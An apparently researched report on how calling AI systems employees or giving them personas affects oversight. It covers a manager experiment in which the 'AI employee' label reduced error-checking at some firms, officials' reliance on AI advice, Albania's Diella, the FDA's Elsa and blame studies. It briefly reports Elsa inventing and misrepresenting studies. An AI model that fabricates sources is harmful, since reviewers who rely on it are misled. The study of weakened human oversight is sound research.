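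Of the 1,261 HR and finance managers whom Wiles and colleagues surveyed, 31 per cent said that their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 per cent said that their company lists AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. These figures may not hold for employers in general, because they are shares of managers rather than firms, and the researchers recruited the managers through a commercial network of experts. Large firms were more likely to list AI agents on a chart. Even at firms that did so, more managers said that their leaders present AI as a tool (76 per cent) than as a teammate (51 per cent).

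The March 2026 version of the paper dates the survey and experiment to January 2025, almost certainly by mistake. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), dates the experiment to 9–16 January 2026, and the university's ethics board approved it in December 2025.

### The same documents under three labels

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers returned for the experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, leaving 813. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents, all containing errors the researchers had planted. Finance managers reviewed budgets, and HR managers reviewed job descriptions. The instructions randomly attributed the documents to an AI tool, to the AI employee ALEX-3 or to a human employee called Alex.

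The main measure of accuracy was the *F1 score*, which rewards reviewers for catching errors and penalises them for false alarms. It combines *recall*, the share of the errors that a reviewer catches, with *precision*, the share of the reviewer's flags that mark real errors:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a set of budgets contains 20 errors, and a manager flags 12 entries, eight of which are errors. Her recall is 8 ÷ 20, or 0.40, her precision is 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67, and her F1 score is 0.50. If she had caught six errors and raised the same four false alarms, her F1 score would be 0.40. If she flagged 120 entries, including all 20 errors, her recall would be perfect, but her low precision would reduce her F1 score to 0.29.

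Across all the managers, calling the drafter an AI employee rather than an AI tool had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The average F1 score was 0.48 with the tool label and nearly identical with the other two labels. Managers told that the drafter was an AI tool caught about 41 per cent of the errors, and reviewers missed most errors under every label.

The results differed at firms that already list AI agents on a chart ("chart firms"). The table compares the AI employee label with the tool label. The last column shows how much the label's effect differed between chart firms and other firms, with a 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from the paper's standard errors.

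| Outcome | Chart firms, tool label | Effect of AI employee label at chart firms | Effect at other firms | Difference between the effects, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1 × 100) | 44 | −6.9 | +1.5 | −8.4 (−16.0 to −0.8) |
| Managers requesting further review | 50% | +22.1 | −3.1 | +25.1 (8.0 to 42.2) |
| Responsibility managers assign to themselves | 51% | −9.3 | +0.5 | −9.8 (−20.1 to +0.4) |
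| Responsibility they assign to the AI system | 19% | +8.4 | +1.7 | +6.7 (−0.7 to +14.2) |

At firms that list AI systems on the organisation chart, accuracy fell by about 16 per cent and requests for further review rose by 44 per cent. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the label affects people only where it is credible. A manager whose company has never given an AI system a job may dismiss the phrase "your AI employee", while one who sees AI systems on the chart every day may take it seriously.

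Crediting the same documents to the human Alex did not reduce accuracy. At chart firms, managers who saw this label scored about 5 points higher than those who saw the tool label and requested further review about 14 points less often, but both estimates are very uncertain.

### How strong the evidence is

The result for chart firms is based on few people. The paper does not give the size of this subgroup, but if it included 23 per cent of the 813 managers, it had about 187 members, or roughly 60 per label. The paper's averages fit that estimate: managers with the tool label assigned themselves 59.2 per cent of the responsibility overall, 61.8 per cent at other firms and about 51 per cent at chart firms, which implies that about 24 per cent of them worked at chart firms. Only 713 managers submitted reviewed documents, so the accuracy result compares about 55 people with the AI employee label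 and about 55 with the tool label.

The size of the effect is uncertain because so few people took part. A rough calculation from the paper's standard errors puts the fall in accuracy at chart firms between zero and 14 points. The evidence of more requests for review is stronger, but both of the table's intervals for responsibility include zero.

The study also had many outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. Its registration lists five kinds of primary outcome, so a simple correction would divide the usual 5 per cent significance threshold by five. The difference in requests for review would still be significant (p is about 0.004), but the difference in accuracy would not (p is about 0.03).

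Preregistration guards against picking a favourable subgroup after seeing the results, but only if researchers name the subgroup in advance. The public registration does not mention chart firms or list responsibility as an outcome, though the detailed analysis plan is not public and may cover both. In the study's favour, the researchers assigned the labels only after managers had said whether their firm had such a chart, so the labels could not have influenced those answers.

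Wiles and colleagues assigned the labels at random, but not the charts, so something else about chart firms could explain why the label had more effect there. They checked daily AI use, the technology industry and company size, and none reproduced the whole pattern. One part of it did appear at firms with 1,000 employees or fewer, where the AI employee label moved about 5.5 points of responsibility to the AI system, even though chart firms tend to be large. Seniority is another possible explanation, since 43 per cent of the managers at chart firms were below director level, compared with 30 per cent at other firms.

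The paper also compares ALEX-3 with the human Alex in a separate table, which shows the same 8.4-point difference in accuracy. The table reports the same regression with a different baseline, so the difference could not have changed and is not independent confirmation.

The descriptions also differ in more than the job title. In the tool version, the manager "recently started using" the tool and drafted the documents with it. In the other version, ALEX-3 has been on the team for six months and drafted the documents itself. People could reasonably check a new tool more carefully than a system with six months of service. But length of service is probably not the whole explanation, because accuracy did not fall with the human Alex label, even though he had also been there for six months and was on the chart.

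Press reports made the finding look more general than it is. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary of a *Harvard Business Review* article by Kropp and three colleagues, reports that managers in a study of more than 1,200 "identified 18% fewer errors" when the work came from an AI employee. O'Donnell (2026) repeated the figure in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, published in *MIT Technology Review*. Both accounts omit that the effect appeared only at chart firms. Across all the managers, the AI employee label reduced the number of errors they caught by less than 1 per cent.

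The 18 per cent figure is probably also for chart firms, because BCG gives it alongside the shifts of 9 and 8 points in responsibility that appear only at those firms. The paper's 16 per cent is the fall in F1, which takes false alarms into account, while "fewer errors" describes recall. This probably explains why the two figures differ. In the March version, recall at chart firms fell by 7.1 points from 37 per cent, a relative fall of about 19 per cent, so the article may have used a slightly different analysis. The July version replaces "accountability" with "delegation" in its subtitle but still reports a fall of about 16 per cent, according to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*.

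### Passing the work on

The label had no clear effect on how confident managers at chart firms were about signing off ALEX-3's work, and it made them more likely to ask for another reviewer. If they simply trusted ALEX-3 too much, they should have been more confident and less likely to want a second check.

These requests are more meaningful because managers had something to lose by asking. When they could request a second review without risking anything, nearly all did. The researchers then attached a stake in tickets. Managers who asked for a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Those who didn't ask kept the tickets they had. Since the average manager caught fewer than half, asking was often the right choice. At chart firms, the AI employee label made managers worse at checking but about 17 points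 more likely to choose correctly whether to ask for help. This estimate is about as uncertain as the one for accuracy.

Wiles thinks managers stop seeing checking as their job. "They're just kind of kicking it down the road," she told HRD. People who find a mistake in a spreadsheet think they made it, but if the firm calls the spreadsheet Steve, they may start to think Steve did. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart* that one manager told the researchers about an AI agent called Kevin. When something goes wrong at that manager's workplace, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

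HRD adds that managers tend to assume their organisation would not have assigned them a bad AI employee. If so, they are trusting their employer's judgement of the system more than the system itself. That trust would be reasonable if the employer had tested ALEX-3 thoroughly, but managers can't tell from the chart whether it did.

Extra reviews could make up for weaker checking, but they would add work. Suppose managers behaved at work as they did in the experiment, and second reviewers caught 37 per cent of the remaining errors, as first reviewers did at chart firms with the tool label. About 51 per cent of all errors would then get through with either label, but the firm would need 44 per cent more second reviews with the employee label. Kropp likewise complains of people "passing the buck" and creating work for others. If the second reviewers also knew that the work came from an AI employee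 and caught only 30 per cent of the remaining errors, about 55 per cent of all errors would get through.

Wiles and colleagues attribute the weaker checking to an *accountability wedge*, a form of accountability gap. People put more effort into a judgement when they expect to answer for it. A manager who drafts a budget with a tool regards it as her own work, but she regards an employee's budget as someone else's work that she supervises. It then seems natural to hold the employee responsible for mistakes. One manager told the researchers that a mistake is "not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Holding an employee responsible makes some sense when the employee is a person the firm can discipline, but not when it is ALEX-3.

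Managers in the survey divided 100 points of responsibility among themselves, their team, the organisation's leaders, the AI system and others. At chart firms, managers who saw the tool label gave themselves 51 points and the AI system 19, while those who saw the AI employee label gave themselves about 42 and the system about 27. When the drafter was the human Alex, managers across all firms gave their team 12 points more than they did with the tool label. This means much of the responsibility went to people who could be held accountable for the work. Managers' feelings about responsibility would not settle whom a court would hold liable.

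These points are weaker evidence than the errors managers missed. A manager who blames "the AI system" may mean the vendor or whoever set it up, and the firm can hold either to account. The experiment also cannot show that feeling less responsible caused managers to check less. Researchers could test that by telling half of the managers who review ALEX-3's work that they will personally have to explain any mistakes, then seeing whether the label still reduces accuracy.

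It is also unclear whether an apparent mind affected the result, since ALEX-3's description mentions a job but no thoughts or feelings. Wiles and colleagues did not measure how much intelligence or experience managers attributed to it. Managers may have made less effort because the chart assigned the drafting to someone else, as they might with work from an outside contractor. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving some managers a named, conversational assistant with no job and others a nameless system with an official role.

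### Does the label win people over?

In the experiment, labelling AI an employee did not make managers more willing to adopt it, although that was one reason for using the label. But about 90 per cent of the managers given the tool label already wanted to adopt AI tools for their work, which left little room for an increase. A sample of reluctant staff would test the effect better.

The label did increase the share of managers who were comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee, from 58 to 69 per cent. Far fewer were comfortable with having one on the organisation chart, including only about a third of those given the tool label.

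Rogelberg reports that the AI employee label also made people 7 per cent more worried about AI replacing them and 10 per cent less trusting of how their company would use it. The March paper's experiment shows no such effect on job worries. In its survey, though, managers worried more about their jobs and trusted their company's use of AI less where leaders described AI as a teammate or employee. Rogelberg's claim may come from these correlations, but they can't establish that the description caused the worry, because firms that describe AI this way may also be more likely to cut jobs.

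Worry about displacement may affect adoption. Merritt and colleagues randomly assigned managers to watch a video about AI's productivity benefits, one about its potential to displace workers, or a placebo. The displacement video reduced managers' intention to adopt AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, a large effect. Listing AI on the organization chart could have a similar effect if staff take it to mean that AI will fill their jobs. Krass reports that one manager told Wiles and colleagues that listing AI on the chart was a good way to make people feel easily replaceable.

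Some independent research is more favourable to treating AI agents as staff. NBER's *Leadership Skills* describes an experiment by Ben Weidmann, Yixian Xu and David Deming in which people who led teams of AI agents well also tended to lead human teams well. This supports Fuller's view that ordinary management skills help in supervising agents. But it doesn't show that managers get better work from an agent when their firm calls it an employee.

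Closer collaboration with AI isn't always better. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) gave 388 employees of a large American retailer the same AI tool and varied only how they had to use it. A protocol that required people to work with the AI in pairs was associated with lower-quality documents.

Two trials may provide more direct evidence. A Peking University trial, *AI as an Employee* (2024), planned to test whether introducing AI as an employee changes how managers judge the creative work of other staff. Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2026), in *Creating AI Coworkers*, registered a field experiment at a large consulting firm whose employees can train AI coworkers on their own knowledge. Half of the employees receive recognition and promotion opportunities for doing so. This experiment tests incentives rather than labels, but it could show how people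 treat AI colleagues in their own workplace rather than in a 20-minute exercise.

A good AI system can make people check less even when it has no job title. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as AI becomes more reliable, motivating people to oversee it becomes harder and more expensive for firms. *Delegation and Verification under AI* reaches a related conclusion with a mathematical model of a worker who weighs the effort of checking. In the model, some workers rationally check less than is best for the institution, even without any psychological bias. The model also shows that a tiny difference in how well people can check may lead to very different behaviour.

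A more accurate AI system could lead staff to stop checking its work, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a clerk values the effort of checking a draft at $2, catches 60 per cent of errors when she checks, and avoids a $100 penalty for each error she catches. If 5 per cent of drafts contain an error, checking saves her an average of $3 per draft (0.05 × 0.6 × $100), so she checks. If a better system reduces the error rate to 2 per cent, checking saves her only $1.20, and she stops. The firm would have to raise the penalty above about $167 to make her start again.

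Giving the system a job title could have the same effect by leading the clerk to expect less of the blame. At chart firms, managers' own share of responsibility fell by about 18 per cent, from 51 points to 42. If the clerk likewise expected to bear only 82 per cent of the penalty, checking would save her $2.46 at the original error rate, so she would still check. But if a check cost her $2.75, it would be worth doing if the system were labelled a tool but not if it were labelled an employee. On this account, the label should matter most for checks that people find barely worth the effort, such as recomputing the totals in a long budget. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with some documents that are quick to check and some that are slow.

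## Governments and regulators

Public bodies use AI systems, for instance to sort benefit claims or plan for floods, and some also decide whether others may use them in clinics, cars or aircraft. An official who uses a system is in much the same position as the manager who signs ALEX-3's budgets, except that a mistake may lead to a public inquiry. An official who regulates a system may never work with it and has to judge it largely from what its developer supplies. Several experiments have studied officials as users, but none seems to have tested whether a system's apparent mind affects regulators' decisions.

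### Advice that an official can defend

In an experiment published in *Risk Analysis*, Zhong and Xu tested whether 322 Chinese emergency officials would adopt an AI system's recommendations. They varied whether the system's reasoning matched the officials' own way of reasoning and whether its wording expressed empathy. Each official saw only one of the four resulting versions. Every official counts towards both comparisons, so if the groups were equal in size, each comparison was between about 161 officials and the other 161.

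Matching reasoning strongly raised adoption, while expressed empathy had a weaker effect of its own. Zhong and Xu conclude that empathy can increase initial acceptance, but only matching reasoning reliably increases adoption, because it gives officials a *defensible rationale*. For example, an official who evacuates a town for a flood that never comes will have to explain why. She can justify the decision to an inquiry by saying that the river was rising by 20 centimetres an hour and that the only road out floods at four metres, but not by saying that the system sounded concerned.

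Suppose an official's usual procedure gives the right answer in 85 per cent of cases and an AI system gives it in 90 per cent. If she follows the procedure and is wrong, the blame does her 20 units of harm, through a damaged reputation or a lost promotion. If she follows a system that she can't explain and it is wrong, the blame does her 100 units of harm. Her expected harm from blame is 3 units with the procedure (0.15 × 20) and 10 with the system (0.10 × 100), so she has a personal reason to choose the less accurate method. If the system gives reasons that reduce the harm from blame to 25 units per error, her expected harm with the system falls to 2.5 (0.10 × 25) and she has a reason to use it.

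Even wrong reasons can protect an official, because they only have to look sound to whoever investigates. The experiment did not vary whether the recommendations were correct, so it can't show whether matching reasoning led officials to good advice or only to advice they were comfortable with.

The finding resembles the one among users of ChatGPT, who followed its advice more when they thought it was intelligent but not when they thought it was conscious. However, a system can reason like an official without seeming to have a mind. For example, a printed checklist can follow an emergency service's logic exactly, but people wouldn't think it understands floods.

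### Advice that confirms what officials think

*‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment that gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock system for predictive policing. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their intuitive professional judgement. Adding explanations had no effect on trust. This suggests a limit to Zhong and Xu's result, since giving reasons may help only when the official already accepts them.

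People can reasonably trust advice more when it agrees with their own view. If an officer and a system each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors, they are both right with probability 0.64 and both wrong with probability 0.04. When they agree, the shared answer is therefore right about 94 per cent of the time. But if developers trained the system on officers' past decisions, it may repeat the officers' errors, and agreement is then much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

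An officer who follows the system only when it agrees with her makes the same decisions she would have made alone. Her accuracy stays at 80 per cent, though she may feel surer of her decisions. The paper on Dutch police concludes that officers' discretion may correct faulty recommendations, but also makes it less likely that a fair system will correct biased officers.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found a more troubling form of this selectivity in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, that compared advice from an algorithm with equivalent advice from a human expert. In the first experiment, 605 people saw a prediction about teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from the algorithm than when it came from the expert, so the experiment showed no sign of automation bias.

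The second experiment, with 904 people, produced the same result and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a negative stereotype, such as a prediction of low performance for a teacher from a stigmatised minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*. It was about as strong when the advice came from the human expert as when it came from the algorithm.

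The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly through an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, how officials rely on algorithms can change, though the experiment can't show how long the change lasts.

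These comparisons are also relevant to AI systems that seem to have minds, although the algorithm had no humanlike features. If advice were much more persuasive when it came from something with a mind, participants should have followed the human expert more than the algorithm, and they did not. However, people may also expect an algorithm to be more accurate than an expert, which could cancel out such an effect.

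### Empathy for the public, and machines that replace a profession

Empathy may matter to officials in another way if an AI system deals with the public on their behalf. König and Weissmueller (2025) studied this in *Why Do Civil Servants Delegate Empathic Engagement with Clients to Artificial Intelligence*, using a *discrete choice experiment* with 300 German civil servants. In this kind of experiment, people choose between hypothetical options with varying features, and researchers infer from those choices how much each feature matters, without asking directly.

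The system's ability to serve clients well was clearly the most important consideration. Efficiency gains and the organisation's norms had a smaller influence. König and Weissmueller take this as evidence that public service motivates civil servants more than saving themselves work does. Hypothetical choices are only moderate evidence for that, because respondents give up nothing by putting clients first in a survey, while staff in an overworked office may be tempted every day by a smaller caseload.

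König and Weissmueller also regard an AI system's empathy as inauthentic and warn that it may undermine the moral integrity of public administration, a problem that better service doesn't remove. A claimant who thinks the office understands her hardship may disclose more, or be slower to appeal, even though no official has read her case.

Officials' general beliefs about AI may matter as well. *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem* (Whyte, 2025) reports a simulated crisis in which national security decision-makers encountered different kinds of AI agency (the part AI played in events). Participants became wary and less willing to act assertively when AI shaped key developments, but not when it was absent or gave human analysts only limited help. Their level of training influenced these effects.

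The caution disappeared among people who thought AI could fully replace their professional practice. According to the VCU Wilder School, where Whyte teaches, this small group accepted risks and went ahead rashly. The school says there were almost 700 American and European participants, while the paper's abstract mentions only the United States.

Whyte calls this mistake the "Great Machine" problem, after the discredited theory that great men make history. People who made the mistake held a sweeping view of what AI in general can do and paid less attention to the particular system they faced. Whyte did not assign these beliefs at random, so people who expect AI to replace their profession may simply be more inclined to take risks. The experiment also concerned an AI-based threat rather than advice from a trusted assistant. Still, it suggests that telling officials how powerful AI is becoming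 could make some of them less careful.

### A cabinet title for a chatbot

Albania has gone further than other governments in giving an AI system a public persona. In January 2025 it launched Diella, whose name means "sun", as a chatbot on e-Albania, the public services portal. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). Diella appears as a smiling woman in traditional dress. The actor Anila Bisha has sued the government, alleging that it used her face and voice for the avatar without permission. The government denies this.

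On 11 September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, an AI system, would become minister for public procurement. Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) describes the intended job as assessing each bid for a public contract independently and objectively. Rama promised that public tenders would be "100% free of corruption".

Diella's legal position is weaker than its title suggests. According to Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*, President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama on 12 September by a decree that also made him responsible for "the establishment and functioning" of an AI ministry called Diella. The later decree appointing the ministers left Diella out. The Albanian Government's own cabinet list also puts the "virtual Ministry" under Rama, and names a human minister of state for public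 administration and anti-corruption.

DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the constitution requires cabinet members to be natural persons. Legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that an AI minister has no constitutional basis. In a video message to parliament on 18 September, Diella said in a calm synthetic voice, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." This self-report could not settle the legal question.

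Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania’s AI Turn*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. Rama is formally in charge of Diella, but it isn't clear that Diella has shaped any decisions. Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, called it "just a chatbot". A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that it had a real decision-making role, and the government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision.

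Little of this had changed by August 2026. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that Diella would eventually help to monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, and that the government had said its decisions would be auditable but had not fully explained how it would oversee tenders. Rama continued to promote Diella abroad, saying at the United Nations General Assembly in September that Albania had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

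By then, prosecutors were investigating AKSHI, the agency that built it. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports 19 suspect procurement procedures with a combined ceiling of about €59 million. Prosecutors allege that officials and businessmen chose winners in advance and inflated prices, and that threats and violence made competitors withdraw their complaints. They have charged the agency's director and deputy director, among others.

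These accusations are unproven. Prosecutors had not indicted anyone by mid-August, and an appeals court later overturned part of the asset seizures they had obtained. On 12 October the former director was still under investigation and had to report to the authorities, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. IntelliNews reports that the tenders in question did not include Diella's development.

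The allegations help show what was missing from Rama's promise. Diella was supposed to resist corruption because, like any software, it can't want a bribe, but the alleged schemes mostly took place before anyone compared the bids. If an official writes the criteria to suit one company and a threat makes its rival withdraw, an impartial assessor will correctly find that the remaining bid is the best one. Whoever controls the criteria and the data can influence the result without bribing the assessor.

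The Albanian government gave Diella a face, a voice and a title, but apparently gave the public no test results. It could have run Diella on several hundred old tenders, including some that courts had found to be rigged, and published how many of the rigged ones it identified and how many honest ones it wrongly flagged. A government can give an AI tool a persona and still test it. The British government named its AI tools for civil servants Humphrey, after the scheming official in the television comedy *Yes Minister*, and in 2025 it published a comparison of one of these tools with human analysts who had sorted the same responses to a public consultation.

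No published study seems to have measured whether Diella's persona made Albanians trust it, so it would be wrong to conclude that it did. It would also be wrong to conclude that Diella has rigged a tender. Opposition members walked out after the video, but they were also disputing the recent election. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, argued in DW that Diella worked mainly as a distraction, because the opposition was "debating an avatar" instead of the government's programme. If he is right, an AI that seems to have a mind can be politically useful even if nobody believes it has one.

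### What regulators see

Regulators might be open to the same influences as managers and ministers. They may watch a demonstration in which a system answers questions thoughtfully, read a developer's claim that the system "understands" risk, or ask the system about its own limits. No published experiment seems to have tested whether any of these affects approval decisions. The results from ChatGPT's users give some reason for concern, but regulators usually work in teams, from files, under rules about what counts as evidence. They also need a defensible rationale, and an impression that the system is thoughtful would be a weak one.

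There is better evidence that a developer's description of a system can mislead a regulator, even when the system has no apparent mind. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS, software that could push down the nose of the 737 MAX. They had withheld that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the FAA believed. The FAA's report on pilot training then omitted MCAS, as did the manuals. Two crashes killed 346 people. A jury later acquitted one of the two technical pilots of fraud.

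Demonstrations can leave regulators with a false impression. In October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then pulled over, dragging her about six metres. The next day, Cruise showed a video to the California Department of Motor Vehicles. The department said the footage ended at the first stop, and it suspended the company's permits that month. A law firm hired by Cruise found that employees had meant to let the full video show what happened, that a poor internet connection had probably interfered, and that nobody mentioned the dragging.

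In both cases, the regulator lacked a fact about how the system behaved. Such gaps could be harder to notice when a system seems to have a mind, if its skill in conversation leaves regulators feeling that they have already seen how it works. The risk is probably greatest where no test is agreed and the rules leave much to judgement, as with a general-purpose assistant. Regulators require a long list of results for an aircraft or a drug, which leaves less room for impressions.

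A fairly simple experiment could test whether a fluent conversation with an AI system makes regulatory staff more willing to approve an application with weak test results, or less likely to ask for missing data. Researchers could give staff the same application with either strong or weak test results, and with either a conversation with the system or a plain table of its outputs. Finding enough participants would be harder than designing the experiment, since few people in any country do this work.

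### Regulators' own assistants

Regulators have also begun to use AI systems themselves. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched Elsa, an assistant based on a large language model, for all its staff. The agency said Elsa could summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels, speed up reviews of clinical trial plans and help choose which factories to inspect. In December 2025 it said more than 70 per cent of staff were using the tool voluntarily.

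In July 2025, current and former FDA employees told CNN that Elsa, the agency's AI tool, had invented studies and misrepresented real ones. One said that anything they had no time to double-check was unreliable. The agency's head of AI accepted that Elsa could hallucinate, as other language models do. Elsa has probably changed a good deal since then, so these complaints are weak evidence of how often it errs now.

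Elsa's effect on the quality of a review depends on how staff use it. Suppose a reviewer who reads a whole application finds 90 per cent of hidden safety problems, and Elsa also finds 90 per cent, whether it is checking or summarising. If she reads everything and then uses Elsa as a second check, they will together miss only 1 per cent, provided their errors are independent. If she reads only Elsa's summary, and notices 90 per cent of the problems it includes, she will miss 19 per cent.

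Regulators may also find it hard to keep their reviews independent. If a company drafts its application with a language model and the FDA summarises it with a similar one, both models may treat the same awkward result as unimportant.

It is unclear whether Elsa's name affects how much FDA staff trust it. The employees who complained to CNN were evidently suspicious despite the name. The European Medicines Agency calls one of its AI tools Scientific Explorer, which sounds less like a colleague, but comparing the agencies would reveal little because the two tools do different jobs for different staff. The FDA could test the name's effect by giving some reviewers the same assistant under a plainer name and checking how often they open the original documents.

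### Robodebt and Horizon

Two of the best-documented failures in government caused by trusting machines too much involve ordinary software with no persona. This suggests that the appearance of a mind is not the main reason institutions place too much trust in machines.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. It took a person's annual income from tax records and, where it had no better information, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. But benefits depended on what people had actually earned in each fortnight. For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and correctly report no income for the other half. Averaging her annual income of A$26,000 would give A$1,000 for every fortnight, so she would appear to have under-reported her income while out of work and to owe money.

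Before Robodebt, staff investigated such discrepancies themselves, for example by contacting employers. The scheme left people to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In 2021, the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

The overreliance on the software was a matter of policy, and it didn't require anyone to think the software was clever. It isn't clear that officials even trusted it. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that the averaging might not be lawful, and from 2017 a member of the tribunal that heard appeals repeatedly found that averaging did not prove a debt. The scheme promised large savings and continued until 2019.

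In the United Kingdom, the Post Office showed something closer to misplaced trust. Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, recorded shortfalls in local branches from 1999. The Post Office treated them as real and demanded that the subpostmasters who ran the branches repay them. Courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting, mostly in cases the Post Office brought. In 2019 a High Court judge found that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

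One fault in Horizon could make an honest branch appear to lose money. In 2015, a subpostmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record a transfer of £8,000 in cash. When the screen did not respond properly, she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. Her branch then appeared to be £24,000 short.

Even rare faults can make such shortfalls poor evidence of theft. If 20 branches in a network of 12,000 have a thief, and the software creates a false shortfall in one honest branch in 200, there will be about 60 false shortfalls alongside the 20 real ones. Three-quarters of the branches under suspicion would be innocent. The software is right about 99.5 per cent of honest branches, but an institution that knows only that it is "99.5 per cent reliable" could easily assume that most of the suspected branches have a thief.

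The law made the mistake harder to correct. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Subpostmasters had little chance of finding such evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the fault records. The presumption led people to accept the computer's output without testing it. A persuasive persona might have the same effect, but the presumption applied to every computer, whether or not it had a persona.

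Robodebt and Horizon show that an institution can rely on a bad system for years even if the system doesn't seem to have a mind. Savings, a burden of proof on the weaker party and control over the evidence were enough. The two cases don't show how common such failures are, because they are famous for having gone so badly wrong. They also don't rule out that a humanlike system would have done more damage. Many subpostmasters remember calling Horizon's helpline and being told that nobody else had the problem. A patient, articulate AI assistant could have given every caller the same answer, and more of them might have believed it. If the Post Office had asked, the assistant could also have counted the calls and reported that dozens of branches were describing the same fault.

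## Who is held responsible when an AI system seems to be an agent

The Post Office blamed people for errors in its software, but institutions can also blame software for decisions that people made. In December 2020, only seven of Stanford Medical Center's more than 1,300 resident physicians got a place in the first round of Covid vaccinations. The hospital's leaders apologised and attributed the mistake to "very complex algorithms", and some protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks". The algorithm was a short set of rules that people had written, so people could blame it without imagining that it had a mind. Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* starts from this case and tests whether people blame software more readily when it seems to have a mind.

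### How an apparent mind could move blame

When people blame someone, they usually judge that the person could have acted differently, could have foreseen the result and meant to break a rule. Those judgements make little sense for a spreadsheet, but if a system seems aware and able to plan, people may see its output as its own choice rather than the result of how someone designed it or set it up. The people who built, bought or approved the system may then seem less responsible, because another agent appears to stand between them and the harm.

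The office workers who ask why their AI agent Kevin made a mistake already talk as if the choice were Kevin's own. But people could blame the system more without blaming anyone else less. An employer usually has to answer for what a clerk does at work, even though the clerk certainly has a mind.

Joo ran three studies in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In the first, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, such as a photo app labelling Black people as gorillas. For each story, they rated how much of a mind the AI system had on a seven-point scale and divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among the system, its programmer, the company and the government. The system received 7.8 per cent on average. Each additional point on the mind scale was associated with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the system and 3.0 fewer for the company.

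In Joo's study, attributed experience was more strongly linked to blaming the system (4.1 percentage points) than attributed intelligence was (1.0). This is surprising if, as Kurt Gray argues, people hold things responsible mainly because they see them as able to think and plan. But Joo measured experience with only two questions, about emotions and personality, and the average answer was 1.6, close to the bottom of the scale.

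The other two studies randomly varied how much the AI system seemed to have a mind. In the second, 163 people read about a system that allocated vaccines or censored news. One version described the vaccine system as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who had a dog and liked hiking and *Star Wars*. Participants rated each party's fault separately. In the third study, 101 people read about a system that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. One version called it Tony, who played the guitar and could "make intentional decisions". These participants had to divide 100 per cent of the fault among the parties.

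| Party | Separate ratings of fault (1–7): plain → humanlike | Share of 100%: plain → humanlike |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 2.4 → 3.0 | 5.8 → 10.2 |
| Company | 5.6 → 6.0 | 29.5 → 23.2 |
| Programmer | 5.8 → 6.1 | 22.5 → 25.4 |
| Company's AI management team | not asked | 31.0 → 30.1 |
| Government | 5.0 → 5.2 | 11.2 → 11.1 |

Participants in both experiments blamed the system more when it was humanlike. The company's share of the blame fell only when participants had to divide a fixed total, so blaming one party more meant blaming another less. When they could rate each party separately, they blamed the company and the programmer slightly more in the humanlike version, though those differences could easily be due to chance.

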